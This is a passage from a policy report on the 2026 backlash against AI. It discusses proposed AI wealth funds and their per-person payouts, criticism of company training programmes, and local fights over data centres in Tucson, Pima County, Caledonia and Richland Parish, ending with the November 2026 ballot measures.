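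Sanders also wants the public to have a say in what the companies do. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His is the only one of the seven plans that would transfer control of the companies along with their wealth.

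Fortune (2026) reported that Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him he could not support a 50% stake but wanted to work with him on the general idea. President Trump also liked the idea, and in Axios' *Trump* (2026) he described a government stake as almost "a partnership with the American public". He had voluntary stakes in mind, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported industry estimates that these would be 1% to 5%.

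Little seems to have come of this. Trump announced a meeting with AI executives, but they had reportedly not received invitations (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). In early July, Axios reported very preliminary talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI, with other companies contributing similar shares (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law under Republicans (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*).

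Opponents of the bill told Columbia Gorge News that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them to move abroad. David Sacks also opposed it, although Ma (2026) reports that he admitted the idea appeals even to conservatives and blamed AI chief executives for its appeal. Fortune (2026) raised a different objection, which also applies to small stakes, calling a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". If the companies donate the shares, taxpayers pay nothing at first, so the stake is a bailout only if the government later rescues a company to protect its investment. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for such a rescue.

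A conflict of interest is harder to avoid. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial stake in any decision about whether to restrict the company's models. Someone who fears both job loss and dangerous AI might therefore welcome the dividend but trust the regulator less.

### How large a fund would have to be

A fund's annual payment per person is its size times the share it pays out each year, divided by the number of people. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion, or about $120 for each of 330 million people. For someone who has lost a job paying $50,000 a year, that would replace about five hours' pay.

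The table applies the same 4% to other sizes. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth about $7 trillion (Newsday, 2026), which implies that the companies as a whole are worth about $14 trillion. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, so 5% of the company would be worth at most $50 billion.

| Fund | Size | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
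| 5% of OpenAI | $50 billion | $2 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $28 billion | $85 |
| A $1 trillion fund | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $120 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $850 |
| A fund that pays everyone $1,000 a month | $99 trillion | $4 trillion | $12,000 |

(Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year because his fund would pay out 5%.)

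A fund that paid everyone enough to live on would have to be about seven times the combined value of all these companies. A smaller fund could still matter if it paid only people who had lost work. Replacing half of a $50,000 wage for 10 million people would cost $250 billion a year, which would require a fund of $6.25 trillion, slightly less than Sanders's estimate. But somebody would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and everyone else would get nothing, which might make the fund less popular.

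The $7 trillion figure is also optimistic, because investors would probably pay less for AI shares after the government had taken half of them. Companies that lose money don't usually pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to make its payments. Futurism criticised OpenAI's version for tying public welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That tie could help people if AI replaced a lot of workers, since AI shares would presumably do best then, just when people would most need the money. But it would hurt them in an ordinary recession that also brought AI shares down.

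### Arguments about the companies' motives

J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, calls Claude Corps, Meta's academy and similar programmes a "rehabilitation campaign". He argues that technology companies treat an accountability problem as a public relations problem. He grants that the programmes may help some workers and non-profits, but thinks no fellowship can repair the damage of two decades of social media, and that Claude Corps exists partly to spread the use of AI. On this view, which is the strongest form of the trust explanation, even a useful programme would win little acceptance if it came from these companies.

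Branch could be right about the motive, but the training could still be valuable. An electrician with a credential and a job has benefited even if Meta paid for her training to improve its image. The motive matters more for promises about the future, because a company that wants good publicity has less reason to keep them once the publicity is over. Anthropic and Meta can both end their programmes once the money they pledged runs out.

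Critics of OpenAI's paper mostly objected that it gave no means of carrying out its proposals. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, said in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) that she had heard most of the ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought the ideas were sound but saw a gap between naming solutions and "building real mechanisms to achieve them". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large won't happen unless someone fights for them. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treated the paper as a kind of advertisement.

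Leicht suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the agenda. So far, some of that money has gone to opposing it. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given millions to a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, and that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield it from liability for large-scale harms. Anthropic opposed that bill. This record is good evidence that OpenAI is not sincere about the audits and safety rules its paper also recommends. It is weaker evidence about the wealth fund, which Altman discussed with both Sanders and the Trump administration.

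Defenders reply that somebody had to start the discussion. Gardels calls OpenAI's paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything American politicians had produced, but accepts that readers should be wary of the company's interests. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that governments are behind and that the paper deserves to be taken seriously as a way to set the agenda, provided the discussion doesn't end with OpenAI. Anthropic has partly conceded the critics' point about enforcement by saying that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard.

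Unions want a say in how employers use AI, which none of the wealth funds would give them. Garekar reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has called for guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts caused by AI, and a ban on automated hiring and firing decisions. National Nurses United insists that hospitals get union approval before introducing technology that affects patients. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres.

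Union contracts, unlike the companies' plans, can also be enforced by an outside arbitrator. Journalists in the NewsGuild won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news site Politico to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. But unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, therefore considers the unions' efforts necessary but insufficient without government retraining. He says the Trump administration has cut federal retraining programmes.

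### Whether the plans changed public opinion

Trump predicted that sharing the companies' wealth would make AI "very popular". No published study appears to have measured opinion before and after any of the seven plans was announced, or asked how many people had heard of it. Goldman thought OpenAI's paper was aimed at policymakers in Washington, not at ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so most Americans may well never have come across it.

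National polls can't fill the gap. Opposition to local data centres rose in Annenberg's surveys over the months when most of these plans appeared, so it would be tempting to conclude that the plans failed. But the effect of a plan on national opinion is roughly

share who have heard of it × change among those who have

If one adult in ten had heard of Claude Corps, and acceptance of AI rose by 10 percentage points in that group, national acceptance would rise by 1 point. A normal poll can't detect a change that small, and bad news about AI in the same months could easily outweigh it.

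The strongest sign of public interest is the 35,000 applications that Meta says an earlier course in fibre installation attracted in its first seven days. People clearly want free training that leads to a job, but this isn't evidence that they, or the neighbours who didn't apply, became more willing to accept AI.

The claim that good plans would reduce the backlash therefore remains untested outside surveys. Its supporters can fairly say that the 2026 plans were too vague, small or little known to count as a test. They should also say in advance what would count as one, because otherwise they could excuse every failure in the same way. A reasonable test would be a law requiring AI companies to pay for wage insurance at a stated rate once unemployment in exposed occupations passed a stated level.

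Raise US could run a smaller test fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which counties in its four states get wage insurance first, then asking people in every county whether they have heard of the scheme and whether AI development should go ahead. It could also describe the scheme as a state programme in some places and as a gift from AI companies in others, to learn whether the sponsor's name changes the response.

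## Local disputes over data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs something from a local government, such as new zoning, public land or a water supply. This gives residents a chance to block the project and gives the developer a reason to offer terms. Local disputes are therefore the best record of what people do, rather than say, when they can refuse AI development. Taking part can mean sitting through a four-hour meeting, which requires more effort than answering a survey.

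These disputes are imperfect evidence of attitudes to AI, because a data centre needs land, water and power whatever its computers are doing. At a vote on a data centre in Pima County, Arizona, in December 2025, opponents wore red to protest against major construction projects, including a proposed mine and the data centre (AZ Luminaria, 2025). People who dislike both presumably object to more than AI. Speakers at such meetings also aren't typical of their towns. National polls put opposition to a local data centre at around 60% (TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives one of the lower figures), but 40 of the 49 speakers at the main hearing in Caledonia, Wisconsin, were against.

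### Tucson rejects Project Blue

Project Blue was Beale Infrastructure's plan to build data centres on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson, Arizona. For two years, officials hid the name of the company they expected to run the site. In 2023, Pima County's procurement director signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for up to five years. AZ Luminaria (2025) obtained the agreement through a records request.

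Some of the officials who had to decide on the project also lacked information about it. County supervisor Matt Heinz told AZ Luminaria (2025) that he had not known about the NDA that supposedly bound him. Nikki Lee, the city councillor whose ward would have included the site, received a briefing in May 2025 but could not tell residents about it until July.

On 17 June 2025 the county supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to Beale for nearly $21 million. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the operator would "be announced in the future". According to AZ Luminaria, the supervisors had heard that the project would create 180 jobs, lower electricity costs for everyone in the area and eventually run entirely on renewable energy. Tucson Electric Power, the local utility, was asking for a 14% rate increase at the time.

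Journalists then reported details that officials had left out. In July AZ Luminaria identified Amazon from a county document. In This Is Tucson, a man who could not confirm the name because of another NDA said the company had warned, "if our name gets out there, we're done." At the end of the month the Star reported that the utility would need a new gas plant to serve the project's second site.

Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land, which means bringing it within the city limits, so that the city could supply water. The terms on offer, which the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* sets out, were unusually detailed:

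- **Source:** Beale would pay for more than $100 million of works to deliver reclaimed water (mostly treated wastewater). After less than two years it would stop cooling with drinking water.
- **Amount:** At full size, two sites would use about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 620 million gallons. This was 6% of the city's reclaimed supply.
- **Replacement:** Beale would replace every gallon or pay the city about $750 per acre-foot to do so. If it replaced nothing itself, it would owe about $1.4 million a year.
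- **Enforcement:** The city would meter the water, and could cut it off if Beale broke the terms.

This comes close to a substantive plan on water. On electricity, Beale promised to pay for grid upgrades made for its benefit and to pay rates that covered the utility's costs, but the city had no comparable way to enforce those promises. Consultants forecast that the city would receive $97 million in taxes over ten years.

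City manager Tim Thomure admitted that NDAs had left a "communication void", and hoped that the published terms would replace "misinformation and speculation". But residents had still not been officially told who would run the site. At a public meeting on 23 July, one speaker said, "I have no idea who's behind all this."

On 6 August the council voted unanimously to end negotiations, without waiting for the public hearing planned for 19 August. According to AZ Luminaria (2025), Lee said the project had "got off on the wrong foot" and that the way companies build data centres isn't sustainable. Councillor Paul Cunningham's main objection was that nobody could guarantee that households wouldn't pay for some of the new power supply. The council therefore had concerns about both trust and the substance of the project, and it isn't clear from the vote which mattered more.

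### Pima County approves a redesigned project

Tucson's refusal did not stop Project Blue, because the county's contract allowed the sale to go ahead without annexation. On 17 September Beale Infrastructure announced a switch to air cooling. It said the new design would use no water for industrial cooling beyond a small amount recirculating in a closed loop.

The redesign came close to testing whether people's stated reasons for opposing a data centre are their real ones. Water had been one of the main complaints, and Beale had now eliminated most of the problem. Yet the main opposition group, the No Desert Data Center Coalition, stayed opposed. On 16 December the supervisors approved an agreement on the new terms by 3–2, with each supervisor voting as they had in June.

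It was an imperfect test because the first phase would still draw up to 286 megawatts, so anyone who cared mainly about electricity had no reason to reconsider. The hearing was less one-sided than earlier ones, though mostly because construction union members came to support the jobs.

The agreement's other terms were looser than Tucson's water terms. Beale promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to match all its energy use with renewable energy, and an independent verifier would check the result every year. AZBEX, a construction news service, reported that Beale planned to do this by buying renewable energy credits. These credits certify that someone generated that much renewable power, but they don't mean that the data centre ran on it. Beale also promised $15 million in donations, about 0.4% of the $3.6 billion it planned to invest in the first phase.

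Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted against the agreement, called it a "press release with an exit door" and complained that the county still did not know who would use the data centre. But the board's chair, Rex Scott, called it enforceable and pointed out that the state already required safeguards for other electricity customers (Scott, 2025, *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project*).

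State officials disagreed about those safeguards too. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), which regulates utilities, approved the power contract by 4–1 on 3 December, and one commissioner said the vote would protect households from paying the data centre's costs. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, challenged the approval in court, arguing that the contract let the utility and Beale set rates between themselves, a power that the state constitution reserves for the commission (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*).

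Beale also seems to have lost its best-known partner because of the redesign. Three sources told the Star that Amazon left because its operations were incompatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead (Arizona Daily Star's *Amazon pulls out of Tucson data center project*). Amazon said it had never committed to the site.

Builders were at work by autumn 2026, and Beale said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the company owning the project's wells had permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year. That is about a twentieth of the water in the plan Tucson rejected, but that plan covered two sites and relied mostly on reclaimed water. Tucson's refusal probably saved a lot of water, but the data centre was still being built next to the city,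 which missed out on the tax revenue and the new waterworks.

### Microsoft withdraws from Caledonia

Caledonia, a village of about 25,000 people in Racine County, Wisconsin, held its first hearing on a data centre on 28 July 2025. The Village of Caledonia's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2025) list 21 speakers, none of them in favour. Most objected to development in a farming area or worried about wetlands, drainage and water. Distrust of Microsoft can't explain these objections, because the public did not yet know that it was the applicant.

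Fran Martin, a village trustee, submitted a statement saying she wanted to know who the owners were, what reputation they had, how many jobs and how much tax they would bring, and how the project would affect noise and energy costs. She wrote that with more information and certainty, the plan "might be more acceptable".

She got the company's name about eight weeks later, on 23 September. The village president, Tom Weatherston, told TMJ4 that the village board had not signed an NDA (*Microsoft behind newly proposed Caledonia data center*). But Martin said that regional development organisations had been planning the project for over a year without telling trustees, who now had two weeks to decide.

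Microsoft met residents on 24 September. Its presentation, Microsoft (2025), said that its "goal" was to cover the cost of the energy it used, and described a special electricity tariff that would make the company bear the long-term risk of any power plant built to serve it. However, state regulators were not due to rule on the tariff until the first half of 2026. Microsoft also could not be definite about its water use because it had not yet chosen a cooling design. Some of its designs need no water for cooling after the first fill, while others need it in hot weather.

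Five days later the plan commission, which advises the village board, held its main hearing. *The Moment That May Have Forced Microsoft out of Caledonia* (Laude, 2025) reports that people laughed when a business representative told the crowd that Microsoft had publicly promised not to cause any increase in residents' energy bills. The laughter is good evidence that people didn't believe the promise, and their disbelief was reasonable because the protection behind the promise did not exist yet.

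The financial benefits were small. Officials estimated that the data centre would bring the village $1.2 million to $1.6 million a year in taxes, or $48 to $64 per resident, and the last building would not be finished until 2038. In the National Security Institute's survey, the median non-supporter wanted a one-time rebate of $10,000.

The commission recommended the rezoning by 5–2 anyway, according to the Village of Caledonia minutes for that night. But Microsoft withdrew on 8 October, six days before the village board was due to consider the rezoning. The company cited "community feedback" and said it intended to find another site in the area, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center* (2025). Martin said she had nothing against Microsoft and was open to talking about a different location.

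The neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant had unanimously approved a Microsoft data centre. Microsoft paid $100 million for land there that had been set aside for Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer that brought far fewer jobs than it had promised. Microsoft was the developer in both villages, so the different reception probably had more to do with the land and the timing. Mount Pleasant was replacing a disappointing factory project, while Caledonia would have lost fields beside people's homes, and by 2025 its residents already had one Microsoft construction site nearby.

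### Meta builds in Richland Parish

Local people had less say in Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana, than in any of the other projects, though it has brought them the most money. Meta, the utility Entergy and state officials negotiated the deal under non-disclosure agreements during 2024. According to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025), Meta would not come without a sales tax exemption on its servers, so the state created one. The state already owned the site and had certified it for industry, so there was no rezoning dispute like the one in Caledonia.

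Diane Cobb, a Holly Ridge resident, told the radio station WRKF (2026) that "nobody told us anything" before the digging began. WBHM's *Construction on Meta’s largest data center brings 600% crash spike* reports that local crashes rose with the construction traffic and that children struggled to hear their teachers over the trucks.

In August 2025 state regulators approved three gas plants for the project after Entergy agreed to stronger protections for household bills, but the Mississippi Free Press reported that non-disclosure agreements hid how much Meta would pay. One commissioner, Jean-Paul Coussan, defended the secrecy in The Lens' *Meta’s data center will be the biggest in the U.S*, saying that releasing the electricity and job figures would have a "chilling effect" on businesses. But without the price, residents could not check whether Meta was covering its costs.

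The local benefits became visible in 2026. Meta (2026) reported that higher tax revenue had funded annual bonuses of up to $50,000 for teachers in the parish, five times the previous year's level. The Pelican Institute, which favours the project, cites sales and use tax receipts of $42.9 million in nine months in *For the Children?*, more than double the year before.

The bonuses may not last. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses, attributes the extra sales tax to construction, which will eventually end. The servers are exempt from sales tax. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that this exemption is worth $3.3 billion to Meta, or $6.6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs originally announced.

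The bonuses show that a data centre can improve life for some residents, but they don't prove that generous terms win people over. They arrived long after the decision, and no one has published a survey of the parish from before and after. Low attendance at protests is not proof of acceptance either. About two dozen people came to a sceptical town hall held by the Sierra Club, an environmental group (Richland Today's *Sierra Club raises concerns over Meta*). Residents who stayed away may have been content, or may have thought it was too late.

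### How the cases compare

| | Tucson | Pima County | Caledonia | Richland Parish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | NDAs, and reporters named Amazon after the county's first vote | Developer known, operator still unknown | Microsoft's name public six days before the main hearing | NDAs throughout the 2024 talks |
| **Electricity** | Promise to cover costs, which the city could not guarantee | State-approved contract, challenged in court | Protective tariff still awaiting approval | Added protections for households, but a secret price |
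| **Water** | Reclaimed water, replaced gallon for gallon | Air cooling with very little water | Cooling method undecided | Meta to invest in local water systems |
| **Local money** | $97 million in forecast city taxes over 10 years | $59 million in forecast county taxes over 10 years, plus $15 million in donations | $1.2–1.6 million a year in forecast village taxes | Teacher bonuses of up to $50,000 |
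| **Did residents believe the promises?** | Many did not | Opponents did not, but unions supported the project | The crowd laughed at the one on energy bills | Unclear, with complaints about secrecy |
| **Outcome** | Unanimous rejection, August 2025 | Approval by 3–2, December 2025 | Withdrawal, October 2025 | Under construction and expanding |

Better terms did not reliably lead to approval. Tucson had the most enforceable water terms and rejected the project unanimously, while Richland Parish had some of the heaviest secrecy and got one of the largest data centres in the country. The outcomes depended at least as much on whether residents had a way to block the project. Caledonia's board still had to vote, and Tucson controlled the water. By contrast, Pima County had already signed a contract to sell the land, and in Louisiana the state made the main decisions.

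### Cancellations, delays and moratoriums

National figures usually come from Data Center Watch, a project that an AI company funds to track local opposition. It counted $64 billion in projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

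McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reported another $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter. This figure isn't comparable with the others if it leaves out projects that were only delayed. Such projects made up $46 billion of the $64 billion counted for 2024 and early 2025.

The label "blocked" can be misleading because some of the computing capacity gets built later or somewhere else. Project Blue was under construction 16 months after a vote in Tucson seemed to end it, and Microsoft left Caledonia to look for land nearby. The totals are best read as a measure of how much trouble opponents cause developers.

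Opposition has become better organised. Stan (2026) reported in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums (temporary bans on new projects) in a total of 14 states. In Maine, a statewide ban failed by one vote in the House.

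### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control and the speed of AI's expansion.

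These votes are better evidence than hearings, because people who would never speak at a public meeting can still vote. Their results also match the polls. But measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are strong, so the near-unanimous result exaggerates how hostile the average town is. The measures also restricted data centres in different ways, and someone who votes for a restriction may accept a project that complies with it.

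Data centres were also an issue in campaigns for higher office, most clearly in Texas. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium. Both are Democrats in a state that Republicans have long dominated. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers."

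These victories show that candidates could oppose data centres and win in Texas, and other politicians will have noticed. But it would be a mistake to credit the wins to that opposition, because few voters named AI as a top issue in Jain's survey that summer and candidates win for many reasons.

### New promises in 2026

Developers responded to the backlash mainly with promises about electricity. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Entergy was building ten power plants and 240 miles of transmission lines for Meta's Louisiana site, all at Meta's expense. Meta had also signed what Entergy calls a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge". In June, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, had told developers in an executive order to protect other customers' bills, invest in local communities and be transparent.

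Consumer groups still doubted that household bills were safe. Meta had sold roughly 80% of the data centre to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and the environmental law group Earthjustice asked regulators to investigate whether the sale weakened customers' protection. Power plants last for decades, and the concern for households is who would have to pay for them if the data centre closed early.

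Microsoft's community pledge, part of its presentation in Caledonia, is broader and vaguer. The company promises to become carbon negative and "water positive" by 2030, train residents, support local suppliers and be a good neighbour. The Wisconsin tariff is a much stronger commitment because a regulator can enforce it. The tariff also resembles Drapeau's proposal that each data centre should pay for its own share of the grid.

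There is little evidence so far that any of this has reduced opposition. Fewer projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, but better terms are only one possible reason. State legislatures are busiest early in the year, and developers may have learned to avoid hostile towns. Opposition rose in Annenberg's surveys over roughly the same months, and in November nearly every town with a measure on the ballot voted for restrictions. These results don't prove that the promises failed, because few voters had received a specific, enforceable offer for their own town.

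### Secrecy, trust and terms

Framing had little effect in these cases. Tucson's officials presented Project Blue as "water positive" and as a model of responsible development, but this didn't persuade its opponents. Pessimistic talk about AI doesn't seem to have mattered much either. The minutes of Caledonia's July hearing contain many references to wetlands, drainage and farmland but none to job losses or extinction, although they only briefly summarise what people said.

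Trust mattered more, but much of the distrust was local and recent. Amodei traces public suspicion of technology companies back decades, whereas residents in Tucson were angry with their own officials about agreements signed in 2023. One organiser there described the process as "engineered to betray us". A former sheriff's deputy who lives near another Louisiana site told the radio station KANW (2026) that he wasn't against data centres and objected only to the secrecy. That kind of distrust is easier to prevent than a general suspicion of Silicon Valley, because a county can refuse to sign such agreements.

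In September 2025, Pima County began requiring officials to disclose company names before any public vote. Ferguson (2026), in *Another secret data center*, found that the rule did not apply to older agreements, one of which had hidden a proposal near the town of Sahuarita.

Openness would not have satisfied everyone. In Marana, another town near Tucson, an ordinance requires developers to disclose their water and power use and find their own water. Beale told the town's planning commission that its data centre would use 95% less water than the farms it replaced. The commissioners recommended the project unanimously, and the audience booed. Some residents oppose a data centre on any terms, and disclosure only helps them organise sooner.

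The terms seem to matter most to people who haven't made up their minds. Martin and Cunningham both gave specific reasons for their doubts, which a developer could have addressed by naming itself in July and getting the power contract approved before asking for the city's consent. But developers usually seek zoning first and settle electricity and water later, so they ask for consent when they can promise the least.

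News coverage could make non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) seem to cause disputes even if they don't, because reporters mostly cover projects that people fight over. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that NDAs are common in data-centre negotiations, so they would be common in disputes even if they caused none. Suppose developers propose 1,000 data centres, 800 of them under NDAs, and residents fight one in ten of each kind. A newspaper reader would see 100 disputes, 80 of them involving an NDA, even though residents were just as likely to fight an open project as a secret one.

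Planning departments' files would be a better source than news reports. Researchers could record, for every data-centre application in a state, when the company's name became public, which guarantees were binding by the time of the vote, and whether anyone objected. Uncontested projects like Mount Pleasant's would then be given the same weight as disputed ones like Project Blue.
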